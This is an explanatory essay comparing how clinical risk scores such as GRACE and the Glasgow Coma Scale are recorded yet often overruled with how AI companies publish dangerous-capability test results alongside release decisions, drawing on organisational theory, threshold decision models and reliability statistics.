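# Why standardized safety scores are reported but often do not decide: clinical risk scores and AI release decisions

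## Clinical scores, clinical judgement and AI release decisions

A clinical risk score uses a published formula and a handful of measurements to estimate how likely a patient is to die or suffer some other outcome. It is one kind of standardized score, a number or category produced by fixed rules from fixed inputs, so that different people scoring the same case should get the same result. Hospitals record such scores for many patients, but clinicians often choose the treatment by their overall impression of the patient. AI companies have adopted a similar routine: before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities and publish results, and their leaders decide what to do. In both settings, people can report a score carefully and still decide on other grounds. Researchers have studied for decades how often this happens in medicine and whether it matters, but the AI record covers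 only a few years.

### How the GRACE score works

Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and includes heart attacks and the unstable chest pain that can precede them. When the electrocardiogram lacks the pattern that calls for emergency treatment, doctors must decide how aggressively to treat. They can go straight to coronary angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a catheter to the heart, images its arteries and, if the anatomy allows, restores blood flow. Or they can reserve angiography for patients who have a positive result on a further test or become unstable.

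The GRACE score, named after the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events, estimates the risk on which that choice is supposed to depend. Granger, Goldberg and colleagues (2003), in *Predictors of hospital mortality in the global registry of acute coronary events*, built it from the records of 11,389 patients, 509 of whom died in hospital. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each finding multiplies the odds of death when the other findings stay the same. Eight findings provided about 90% of the predictive information. Cardiac arrest on arrival multiplied the odds by 4.3, each step up the Killip scale (a four-grade bedside rating of heart failure) by 2.0, and each ten years of age by 1.7. In two other groups of patients, the model gave a patient who died a higher estimated risk than one who survived 84% of the time in one group and 79% in the other.

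The score converts odds into points so that clinicians can add at the bedside instead of multiplying. Cardiac arrest adds 39 points, each step on the Killip scale adds about 20, and each decade of age in later life adds about 17. The example below is an invented patient, a 72-year-old woman with chest pain. Her points come from the table in Guideline Central's *AHA NSTE-ACS Guidelines*, a pocket version of the American recommendations.

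| Input | Finding on admission | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 72 years | 75 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 130 mm Hg | 34 |
| Heart rate | 95 beats per minute | 15 |
| Creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) | 1.0 mg/dL | 7 |
| Killip class | I, no signs of heart failure | 0 |
| Cardiac arrest at admission | No | 0 |
| ST-segment deviation (a shift in part of the heart trace) | No | 0 |
| Raised cardiac enzymes, such as troponin | Yes | 14 |
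| Total | | 145 |

In the same table, a total of 140 corresponds to a 2.9% risk of dying in hospital and a total of 150 to 3.9%, so her risk is about 3.4%. Totals run from 1 to 372, and over most of that range ten extra points multiply the odds of death by roughly 1.4.

Clinicians usually see the score as a risk band. Totals of 1 to 108 are low risk, 109 to 140 intermediate and 141 to 372 high. A European trial protocol, *Improving the management of non-ST elevation acute coronary syndromes*, gives the risks of death in hospital for these bands as under 1%, 1 to 3% and over 3%. The woman in the example is therefore high risk. If she were 69 and every other finding were the same, she would get 58 points for age instead of 75, and her total of 128 would put her in the intermediate band.

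The original GRACE design did not sort patients into risk bands. Backus, Six and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*, count this as a drawback because it leaves a doctor with a number that is hard to interpret. The cut-offs at 108 and 140 are tertiles, which split the patients of the original study into three groups of about equal size, so they reflect who was in the registry. A decision threshold is instead the level of risk above which one action becomes better than another. To use 140 as a decision threshold, a guideline writer needs separate evidence that patients above it gain more from early treatment than they lose.

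According to MDCalc, an online library of medical calculators, the 2023 European and 2025 American guidelines both support using a GRACE score above 140 to select patients for early angiography. In *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019) cite an existing distinction between assistive rules, which give a clinician only a probability, and directive rules, which also recommend an action. GRACE began as an assistive rule and became partly directive when guidelines tied treatment to a cut-off.

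A score with fixed rules can still be ambiguous. GRACE has several versions, and *GRACE scores or high-sensitivity troponin for timing of coronary angiography* compares five calculations. Some estimate the risk of death in hospital, and others estimate the six-month risk of either death alone or death or heart attack. "GRACE 140" in a chart could therefore mean more than one thing if the version isn't given. Killip class is also open to interpretation, because it depends partly on the judgement of whoever examines the patient.

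### Gestalt

The usual alternative to a score is gestalt, an experienced practitioner's overall judgement, formed without explicit rules for weighing the evidence. A cardiologist, for example, forms a view from how the patient looks, how they describe the pain, how frail they seem and what happened to similar patients.

GRACE omits some of that information, with no input for frailty or for other illnesses as such. Backus and colleagues complain that the established heart scores also neglect the patient's own account of the symptoms, on which clinicians rely heavily. Their preferred tool, the HEART score, asks the doctor to rate the history as slightly, moderately or highly suspicious, and gives 0, 1 or 2 points accordingly. A standardized score can therefore include some gestalt. The case against gestalt is that it is open to bias, and that two doctors may weigh the same facts differently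 without either being able to show how they reached their judgement.

### How an AI company gets from a test to a release

The practice of publishing test results with an AI model is older than the worry about dangerous abilities. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses and measured performance, broken down where relevant by groups such as age, sex or skin type. The aim was disclosure, so that people considering a face detector, for example, could check whether it worked on faces like their users'. Frontier AI companies now publish a longer version, called a system card, with a new model to report its tests, limits and safeguards.

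Those tests include dangerous-capability evaluations, which examine whether a model could give serious help with something severely harmful, or carry it out itself. The three dangers that companies most often test for are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve companies that have published a safety framework, a written policy that links test results to safeguards and release. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

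The process starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause a catastrophe. The company derives a threshold from this account. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Staff and outside experts then test the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR lists trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

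The company next compares the results with the threshold, adds safeguards if it judges that the model has reached it, and decides whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to release the model. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and at the Critical level it must have safeguards even during development. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).) The system card comes out with the model, so the company has usually made its decision by the time outsiders can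 read the scores.

Safety frameworks attached actions to these scores, roughly as guidelines did for GRACE. The large difference is that a GRACE total can be compared directly with the cut-off of 140, whereas most capability thresholds are described in words and many of the tests produce percentages. Someone has to judge what a percentage implies about what a novice with bad intentions could do with the model. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Earlier in the year, Anthropic (2026) had written that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

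OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar process for its model Astra. The company combined test results with expert assessments to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, and after more testing it placed the model at that level. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely much more heavily on numerical benchmarks. But in most of these frameworks, people use overall judgement both to interpret the score and to decide what to do about it.

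### Four questions about any score

Whether a score "matters" to a decision is too vague to test. It helps to break it into four questions:

1. Was the score recorded?
2. Did the decision-maker see it?
3. Did action vary with it?
4. Would a different score have led to a different action?

They get harder to answer as they go down, and a yes to one leaves the next open.

A recorded score may reach the decision-maker too late or not at all. GRACE requires blood test results, which take time, so a junior doctor could complete the form after a senior colleague has already chosen a treatment. In an AI company, executives could read a recommendation from their safety staff without looking at the underlying test results. An auditor who finds a score in a patient's chart or a system card can therefore tell that someone produced it, but not whether the decision-maker saw it.

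Seeing a score also does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. *Behavioral Influence of Known Prognostic Markers on the Cardiologist's Decision* (Carvalhal, Souza and colleagues, 2019) examined a Brazilian coronary care unit where doctors were required to calculate the GRACE score. The average score was almost the same in patients assigned to early angiography and in those who were not.

Even if treatment varies with the score, doctors may be responding to the same findings the score uses rather than to the score itself. In the Brazilian unit, doctors more often chose angiography for patients with raised troponin or ST-segment deviation, both of which add points to GRACE. If doctors at another hospital responded to those two findings but never calculated the score, a researcher who calculated it afterwards would probably find that high-scoring patients had more angiography, and might wrongly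 conclude that the score had influenced treatment. The same could happen with AI. A model that scores higher on a hacking test is likely to have abilities that had already alarmed the staff who work with it, and they might have asked for tighter safeguards without the test.

To tell whether a score influenced decisions or merely coincided with them, we need to compare decisions made with the score and decisions made without it. To make this comparison, researchers in the UKGRIS trial, reported in *Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital*, randomly assigned English hospitals either to standard care or to managing patients by GRACE and its associated guidelines. No one can run that trial on AI releases, because a company releases a given model only once and there are few companies. The evidence has to come from what a company committed to do before it had the result,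 and from cases where the plan changed after a late result arrived.

If every model a company has tested so far fell below its threshold, the company will have released them all on ordinary terms. With no variation in the record, we can't tell whether the threshold affects decisions, and the company might still hold back a model that exceeded it. A hospital with hundreds of patients on both sides of a cut-off seldom has this problem, but an AI company with a handful of releases may have it for years.

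### What people mean by "ignoring" a score

The complaint that doctors or companies ignore their scores runs together three kinds of conduct, which have different causes and deserve different verdicts.

Sometimes nobody calculates the score. In *Risk stratification in non-ST elevation acute coronary syndromes*, Corcoran, Grant and Berry (2015) report an audit at their own hospital in Glasgow covering four months of 2011. Of the 55 patients whom the emergency department had referred with acute coronary syndrome, only 34.5% had a GRACE score in their notes. Corcoran and colleagues suggest that staff did not know about the score, had no access to the website, or had no time to return to the score once the blood results arrived. Staff may also have been confused because the tool gives both a percentage and a points total. A special chest pain form did not raise the figure. The equivalent in AI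 is a company releasing a model without running the test.

Elsewhere, people calculate the score but it has no effect, which is how Carvalhal and colleagues interpret their results from Brazil. An AI company would be doing the same if it ran its tests and published the results, but would have released the model in the same way whatever the results were.

Finally, someone may consider the score and overrule it for a stated reason. Corcoran and colleagues describe a 35-year-old smoker with raised troponin and an otherwise unremarkable examination. His GRACE score for death or heart attack within six months might be only 87, because the score depends so heavily on age. An elderly patient with raised troponin and old, unchanging abnormalities on the heart trace would score above 140. Under the British guidelines of the time, the older patient could go for urgent angiography while the younger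 one got drugs, even though he might have a badly narrowed artery that a cardiologist could treat. A doctor who sends the younger man for angiography and records why has considered the score and overruled it. The score's own instructions allow this, since MDCalc warns users not to plan treatment from GRACE alone.

The documentation-decision gap is the difference between what a recorded score indicates and what people then do. A gap opens when someone overrules a score, and one can also open when someone calculates a score but it has no effect on the decision. If nobody calculates the score, there is no gap because there is no recorded score to compare with the decision. Anyone auditing charts can't tell whether a score was overruled or had no effect unless the doctor wrote down a reason.

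Carvalhal and colleagues address this by accepting that doctors will sometimes overrule GRACE because of a patient's circumstances or wishes, but arguing that this should not happen often enough to erase the difference in risk between patients who get early angiography and those who do not. That seems right if the reasons vary from case to case, but it is less convincing if many doctors share one reason. Older patients get many GRACE points for their age, and they are often frail in ways the score does not capture. If cardiologists regularly judged that such patients would do badly with angiography, their overrides would all withhold it from patients with high scores. That could flatten the relationship between score and treatment even if every doctor took the score into account.

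A system card has space to explain why a company overruled a score, while a crowded hospital chart may not have space for a clinician's reasons. For example, a company might report a high score on a biology test but argue that novices still could not make a weapon with the model's help. Outside biologists can then challenge that argument. If the company reports the score and releases the model without explanation, readers cannot tell whether anyone considered the score.

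## Theories of why organisations record scores they do not act on

A score that changes no decision may still be worth recording for another purpose. Sociologists and management scholars have mostly explained such records by their audience, which may include superiors, inspectors, courts and the public. Decision theorists have a less suspicious explanation, which is that even a good score often leaves the best action unchanged. These explanations could all be true in the same hospital, but they make different predictions about when people fill in a score, who reads it and what happens when it is high.

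### Scores as evidence of good conduct

In 1981 Martha Feldman and James March asked why organisations collect so much information that they never use. *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a summary of their paper on the management blog Eight to Late, describes how people often request reports they don't read, or decide before the information arrives. If information served only to help people choose, they would gather it before choosing, use whatever was relevant, and request more only after using what they had.

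Organisations collect more information than they use, partly for practical reasons. People can absorb only so much, and the staff who gather information are often not the staff who use it. Organisations also collect information to monitor their work, and most of it matters only if something goes wrong. But Feldman and March thought that appearances mattered too. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a manager chose well, but they can see whether the manager consulted the evidence. Gathering a lot of information therefore signals competence and reassures people, even if none of it affected the choice.

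If hospitals record risk scores to look careful, we should find clinicians completing many of them after they have chosen the treatment, and taking more care when a senior colleague will read the chart. A different score would not change the treatment. Hospitals that record scores for monitoring would look much the same on most days, because most scores are unremarkable. Their behaviour should differ when a score is alarming, because people who are monitoring should then act, while people who only want to look careful have no reason to.

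Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, apply a similar idea to whole organisations. Societies develop shared beliefs about what a well-run organisation has, such as a personnel department, safety rules or economic forecasts. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people take it for granted that the arrangements work. An organisation that adopts the arrangements gains legitimacy, so investors, courts and the public treat it as sound. This helps it survive whether or not its work improves. Econometric analyses, for example, can help justify a company's plans to investors even if no one reads or believes the analyses.

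General rules often fit particular cases badly. Meyer and Rowan mention a conventional medical treatment that makes little sense for a particular patient. An organisation would do worse work if it strictly enforced such a rule, but would lose standing if it openly dropped it. Many organisations therefore keep the rule on paper and let professionals use their own judgement. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of formal procedure from actual practice decoupling. It survives because managers and outsiders assume that everyone acts in good faith and don't inspect closely. Meyer and Rowan do not consider decoupling fraudulent, and they think it may even get the best work out of people whose formal rules conflict with practical demands.

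Hospitals that decouple scoring from treatment would have similar scoring policies but different treatment habits. They would adopt a score once a guideline endorsed it, without checking that it helped their own patients. They would also count how many charts contain a score but not compare the scores with the treatments. The missing comparison seems the most informative sign to me, since a hospital that wanted its scores to guide treatment would check whether they did. Similar policies are weaker evidence, because organisations also copy policies that work.

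Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment in Britain and North America, beginning in the early 1980s, and attributes its growth to political demands for accountability. Notes on the book from a French seminar, Cnam's *Séminaire "Philosophie et Management"*, add that this growth depended heavily on auditors checking systems. An auditor may be unable to judge whether a cardiologist treated 300 patients well, but can easily confirm that the ward has a scoring procedure and that 95% of charts contain a score. The check then becomes a ritual that satisfies the demand for accountability without anyone examining the treatment.

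If Power's account is right, completion rates should rise before an inspection while treatment stays the same. If treatment also changes, the audit has affected more than paperwork, perhaps because having to enter a score makes doctors think about it. Josephine Maltby rejected Power's diagnosis in *There is no such thing as audit society*, though she acknowledged that his terms had spread well beyond accounting. Their popularity is a reason to use them carefully, because people can easily call any form they dislike filling in a "ritual".

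### Protection against blame

Some people keep records because they expect others to judge their decisions later. Feldman and March observed that decision-makers know many of their choices will look wrong in hindsight, so they gather information about more possible outcomes than they can use. Meyer and Rowan note that managers whose plans have failed can use the analyses on file to show that they followed prudent procedures. An unenforced "No Smoking" sign can likewise protect an employer from a charge of negligence.

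Doctors have said similar things about clinical scores. Pautrat, Palluau and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the general practitioners' point of view about clinical scores*, ran focus groups with 21 family doctors in central France. One doctor said that a score "can protect us" legally, but that telling a family the patient who died had scored only 1 would be little comfort. A high score made the doctors worry that they had missed something and led to more tests, but a reassuring score did not reassure them much.

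We should expect that asymmetry from defensive record-keeping. If a doctor records a high score and does nothing, and the patient comes to harm, the chart becomes evidence against the doctor. A cautious doctor will therefore act on a high score or write down a reason not to. Treating a patient despite a low score carries much less legal risk. So defensive record-keeping can affect treatment a lot, mostly by increasing it. It also gives people a reason not to calculate a score that might be high, and an auditor will find it hard to tell whether they avoided the calculation or forgot it.

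### Scores kept for other uses

The same French doctors gave several reasons for scoring that had little to do with choosing a treatment. A score is quick to pass on by telephone, and the colleague will know what it means. It can help an undecided patient. Repeating a score can reveal an improvement the patient hasn't noticed, which is even more useful when different staff see the patient each time. Some doctors used scores because they could bill for them, and one said, "The value of the test is the money!" Others didn't know how to bill for a score or felt uncomfortable charging for one.

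Scores also allow comparisons between hospitals whose patients differ in risk. Suppose 4% of heart patients die at one hospital and 2% at another. If the patients' scores predicted 5% deaths at the first and 1.5% at the second, the first hospital did better than expected, despite its higher death rate, and the second did worse. The comparison would be just as good if clerks calculated the scores after treatment had ended.

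If organisations record scores for these uses, staff will complete the scores that a colleague, insurer or ranking requires and neglect the others. They may finish the required scores late, and stop recording them when the fee or ranking ends. Where a score affects payment or reputation, staff have a reason to skew it, because a hospital looks better if its patients appear sicker than they were. But a score meant only for handover or billing hasn't failed if it doesn't change treatment.

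A score can also shape a doctor's thinking without appearing in the chart. Some of the French doctors had learned a score's questions so well that they asked them during consultations without adding up a total.

### When no result could change the action

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the standard rational account in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They started with a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease and must choose between treating, testing and doing nothing. Treating helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who does not. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the algebra. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *B* the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The two choices are equally good when

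*p* × *B* = (1 − *p*) × *H*

and solving for *p* gives the decision threshold:

threshold = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Real thresholds can be this low. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for doctors, considers patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. Many doctors say they would start these patients on blood thinners if the probability of a clot were only 5 to 10%.

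A score is useful for this choice only if it can move the patient across the threshold. How far it moves the probability depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often a result occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. Suppose an invented score comes out high in about 71% of patients with the disease and 29% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.5 for a high score and 0.4 for a low one. The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, meaning the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that they don't. For a patient whose doctor starts at 30%, with a treatment threshold of 10%, the calculation is:

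| Step | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 | 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 |
| Multiply by the likelihood ratio | 0.43 × 0.4 = 0.17 | 0.43 × 2.5 = 1.07 |
| Convert back to a probability | 0.17 / 1.17 = about 15% | 1.07 / 2.07 = about 52% |
| Compare with the 10% threshold | Treat | Treat |

The score is informative, since a patient at 52% is in a very different position from one at 15%, but the doctor should treat in either case. Only a result with a likelihood ratio below about 0.26 would take this patient below the treatment threshold.

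If another patient starts at 15%, the same low score reduces the probability to about 7%, and the doctor should withhold treatment. This score can change the decision for any patient who starts between about 4% and 22%. Outside that range, neither a high nor a low score moves the probability across the 10% needed to justify treatment. Pauker and Kassirer call the two ends of such a range the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. If the test is risky, the range in which it is worth doing is narrower.

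The real range for a clinical score may be even narrower. The calculation assumes that the score adds information to the doctor's starting estimate, but the doctor has often already used the same facts. If a cardiologist already thinks a patient is at high risk because she is 72 and has raised troponin, the GRACE points for age and troponin should not raise that estimate again by the full amount.

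GRACE also needs a slightly different threshold, because it estimates the risk of death in patients who already have a diagnosis. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive this threshold by dividing the harm of treatment by the proportion of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. In an invented example, if early angiography prevented a fifth of deaths but killed 0.5% of patients, it would be worthwhile above a risk of 0.5% / 0.2 = 2.5%. The 72-year-old woman in the earlier example had a risk of about 3.4%, so she should have the procedure. But the formula also lets patients weight harms and benefits differently. If she minded a death caused by the procedure twice as much as one caused by the disease, her threshold would be 5% and she should decline. Two patients with the same score can therefore have good reasons to choose differently.

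Doctors do not seem to do this arithmetic, at least not accurately. In *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, De Alencastro and colleagues (2020) gave family doctors in Switzerland and the United States written cases of sore throat and possible appendicitis. The researchers took each case's true probability from studies of an established score, but did not show it to the doctors until the end. Only 39% of the doctors' estimates for sore throat and 29% for appendicitis fell in the right range. Their decisions still mostly agreed with the recommendations, and the researchers suggest that the doctors were relying on clinical judgement or weighing things other than the risk of disease.

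The doctors' implied thresholds could also be far from the official ones. For sore throat, doctors became more likely than not to treat without further tests only when the probability of a bacterial infection reached 88%, whereas the recommendations called for treatment at a little over 50%. The doctors may have wanted a quick throat swab before they prescribed antibiotics, but an auditor would see a gap between score and treatment in many such cases. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that clinicians have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds seemed implausibly different from those doctors apply in practice.

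The model explains why a score might have no effect, but not why anyone recorded it. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* recommends ordering a test only when its result could change what the doctor does, and the French doctors had a version of the same rule, "No treatment, no test". Someone who followed this rule would not score the patient at 30%. A hospital might still score everyone because scoring takes little effort and it's simpler to have one rule for all patients. If that isn't the reason, many scores for patients far from any threshold suggest that the hospital has one of the other motives.

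### The broken leg

A doctor may also overrule a score because of something it leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, so it would be a mistake to keep its prediction.

Gordon Allport, another psychologist, had made a much broader objection in 1942. He argued that even if 80% of young offenders from broken homes offend again, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because the outcome depends on the pattern of his own life. Meehl agreed that every case is unique but still thought we could learn something about a group's members from its frequencies. I think Meehl was right, because if uniqueness were enough to set a formula aside, nobody could use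 one even for the patients it describes well.

The broken leg is a good exception because anyone can verify it and it almost settles the question. A feeling that a patient "looks better than the numbers" has neither advantage. In 1989 Meehl, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, argued that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so that they spoil more correct predictions than they rescue wrong ones. (Studies that compare formulas with clinicians mostly favour the formulas.)

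Overriding a formula can make its predictions less accurate. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right, and a doctor reverses 20 of them. If the doctor picked those 20 at random, about 16 would have been right, and the total would fall from 80 to 68. To keep the total from falling, at least half of the reversed predictions must have been wrong, although only a fifth of all the predictions were. The doctor therefore has to be at least two and a half times better than chance at finding the formula's mistakes. A doctor who knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as a patient's broken leg, easily meets that standard, but one who relies on a vague impression may not.

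If clinicians overrule scores only for good reasons, their overrides should be fairly rare, rest on facts a colleague could check, and lead to better results than following the score would have. If they treat too many patients as exceptions, overrides will be common and results worse. It's impossible to tell which is happening from a single chart, so someone has to follow up the patients.

### How AI companies differ from hospitals

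Checking scores against later outcomes is much harder for an AI company than for a hospital. A hospital sees thousands of fairly similar patients, and the researchers who built GRACE could learn from hundreds of deaths. An AI company releases a few models, each with different abilities from the last, and it hopes never to see the catastrophe its tests are about. Even if we treated releases as alike and independent, ten without a catastrophe would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a risk of up to 26% per release. A company may also never learn that someone used its model to plan an attack.

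Without data on outcomes, nobody can calculate a reliable likelihood ratio for a dangerous-capability test or show that an override was correct. Meyer and Rowan expect ceremonial procedures to be common in this situation, because outsiders who can't judge an organisation's output have to judge its procedures instead.

The threshold model suggests a more charitable reason why a company's scores might have no effect. Suppose a company considers the catastrophe that strong safeguards would prevent to be 10,000 times as bad as applying them needlessly to a harmless model. It should then apply them if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 0.01%. If the company initially puts that chance at 1%, a reassuring test result would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.01 to justify leaving the safeguards off. This means a dangerous model would have to pass the test only a hundredth as often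 as a harmless one, which is hard to achieve if the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. The company should therefore apply the safeguards whatever the score. These numbers are invented. The same reasoning would justify releasing without safeguards whatever the score only if the company thought the danger extremely unlikely or the safeguards very burdensome.

An AI company also scores its own product, and it loses money if the result delays a release. Hospitals have financial incentives too, as billing shows, but a doctor does not usually earn more by finding that a patient is at low risk. An AI company would bear all the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may set a higher threshold for acting than the public would. It also chooses which tests to run, how hard to test the model and what to publish. Feldman and March expected people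 to discount information from those with a stake in the decision, and readers of a system card have reason to do so unless outsiders can check the results.

With those differences in mind, the explanations lead to these predictions:

| Explanation | In a hospital | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Signal of competence | Clinicians complete scores after choosing the treatment, and alarming scores change nothing | Leaders settle the release before the results arrive, and published tests multiply without affecting it |
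| Decoupling | Hospitals share a scoring policy but treat differently, and nobody compares scores with treatments | Companies publish similar frameworks but release differently, and avoid checks on whether they followed them |
| Audit as ritual | Completion rises before inspections, but treatment stays the same | Reports cover every required heading, and reviewers check that tests took place but not what followed |
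| Protection against blame | High scores lead to more treatment, but low scores rarely lead to less | Worrying results bring extra safeguards or long justifications, and staff avoid tests that could leave a damaging record |
| Communication, billing and comparison | Staff complete the scores that colleagues, insurers or rankings need | Companies favour tests that customers, governments or rivals also use |
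| Threshold model | Scores change treatment only for patients near the threshold | Results change safeguards only when the company is unsure and the test is informative enough to settle the matter |
| Broken leg | Overrides are rare, rest on checkable facts and improve outcomes | Overrides are rare and come with published reasons that outside experts can check |

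## Reliability studies: do different clinicians give the same score?

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same score for the same case. If two doctors often gave the same patient different scores, clinicians would have a good reason not to act on a score when treating any one patient, because it would depend partly on who filled in the form. Reliability does not guarantee validity, since two doctors can agree on a score that predicts little. Whether scores predict outcomes better than clinicians do is a separate question.

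Most of GRACE should be easy to reproduce, since a patient's age and blood results do not depend on who enters them. The exception is Killip class, which depends on the doctor's examination. If a second doctor heard fluid in the lungs of the 69-year-old woman from the earlier example and put her in Killip class II, her total would rise from 128 to about 148, moving her from the intermediate band to the high one.

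### How researchers measure agreement

In the usual study, two clinicians examine the same patient a few minutes apart, and neither sees the other's score. The researchers repeat this with a hundred or more patients and count how often the two scores match. The raw percentage makes the raters look better than they are, because two people who were guessing would sometimes match too. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two doctors sort 100 patients into high and low risk:

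| | Doctor B: high | Doctor B: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: high | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Doctor A: low | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 patients, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each doctor calls 30% of patients high. If they handed out labels at that rate without looking at the patients, both would say "high" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of patients and both would say "low" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

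kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 = about 0.52

The doctors achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. By a common convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

Kappa falls when one category is rare. Suppose the doctors again agree on 80 patients, but this time on 2 high and 78 low, and split the other 20 evenly as before. Each doctor now rates only 12% of patients high. Chance agreement rises to 0.12² + 0.88², or about 0.79, and kappa drops to about 0.05. This low kappa reflects how little the doctors agree about who is at high risk, although statisticians call the result a paradox. Doctor B gave a high rating to only 2 of the 12 patients whom Doctor A rated high. The doctors still agree well about who is at low risk, and a single kappa can't show both results.

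Walsh, Thornton and colleagues (2014), in *Approaches to describing inter-rater reliability of the overall clinical appearance*, studied whether emergency staff agree on which feverish children look ill. Two clinicians separately assessed each of 159 children under two, and each rater judged that about three quarters of them looked well. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.22. Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement in a way that rare categories distort less, was 0.64 for the same ratings. By the usual labels, the first figure indicates fair agreement and the second substantial agreement, so readers need the table of ratings as well as the statistic.

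### The Glasgow Coma Scale

The Glasgow Coma Scale, introduced in 1974, rates how conscious a patient is. The examiner gives 1 to 4 points for eye opening, 1 to 5 for speech and 1 to 6 for movement, so the total runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert).

*Interrater reliability of Glasgow Coma Scale scores in the emergency department* (Gill, Reiley and Green, 2004) measured how often physicians agreed on the scores of adults who arrived at a trauma centre with altered consciousness. Two senior emergency physicians, from a pool of 19 (NEJM Clinician, 2004), scored each patient within five minutes of each other. Their total scores were identical for only 32% of the 116 patients. They gave the same score for eye opening in 74% of patients, speech in 55% and movement in 72%.

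The total does worse because it collects the errors of all three parts. If errors in one part had nothing to do with errors in another, the physicians would have matched on all three in 0.74 × 0.55 × 0.72 = 29% of patients, which is close to the 32% with matching totals. (Totals can also match by luck, when an extra point for speech cancels a missing point for movement.)

In *The reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale*, Reith, Van den Brande and colleagues (2015) reviewed 52 studies covering 13,142 patients and reached a more favourable conclusion. They rated only seven studies as good, including the one by Gill and colleagues. In those seven, 85% of the kappas were at least 0.6, compared with 56% in the poor studies. The total score was again less reliable than its three parts, with 77% of its kappas in the good studies reaching 0.6, compared with 88 to 94% for the parts. Reith and colleagues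 concluded that the scale's reliability was adequate but not good enough for such an important instrument.

These results are compatible because the physicians in the trauma centre seldom gave identical totals, but their totals rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.86. That is good enough to tell a drowsy patient from a comatose one or to compare large groups of patients, but not to distinguish a score of 8 from a score of 9.

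In a newer study from Nanjing, China, *Inter‐rater Reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale Between Triage and Resuscitation Nurses*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave emergency nurses 19 hours of training and included only those who passed the tests. Pairs of nurses then scored 875 trauma patients. The weighted kappa for the total score was 0.96, yet the nurses gave the same total in only 65% of cases. The two figures are compatible because the weighting squares the size of each disagreement, so a one-point difference counts for only 1/144 as much as the largest possible difference, 12 points.

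Training may not explain why exact agreement was 65% in the study by Zhang and colleagues but 32% in the study by Gill and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, and their patients were probably easier to score. The study excluded anyone who had recently taken alcohol or sedatives, and only 26% of its patients had a brain injury, whereas every patient in the study by Gill and colleagues had altered consciousness.

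### Where the disagreements come from

Much of the disagreement comes from having to interpret what the patient does. The Nanjing nurses agreed least often on movement, where they had to distinguish a patient who quickly pulls an arm away from pain (4 points) from one who slowly bends it across the body (3 points). The odds that two nurses would agree were also about a fifth as high for patients with a brain injury as for other patients. Reith and colleagues found that raters tend to agree more about patients who are nearly alert or deeply unconscious than about those in between.

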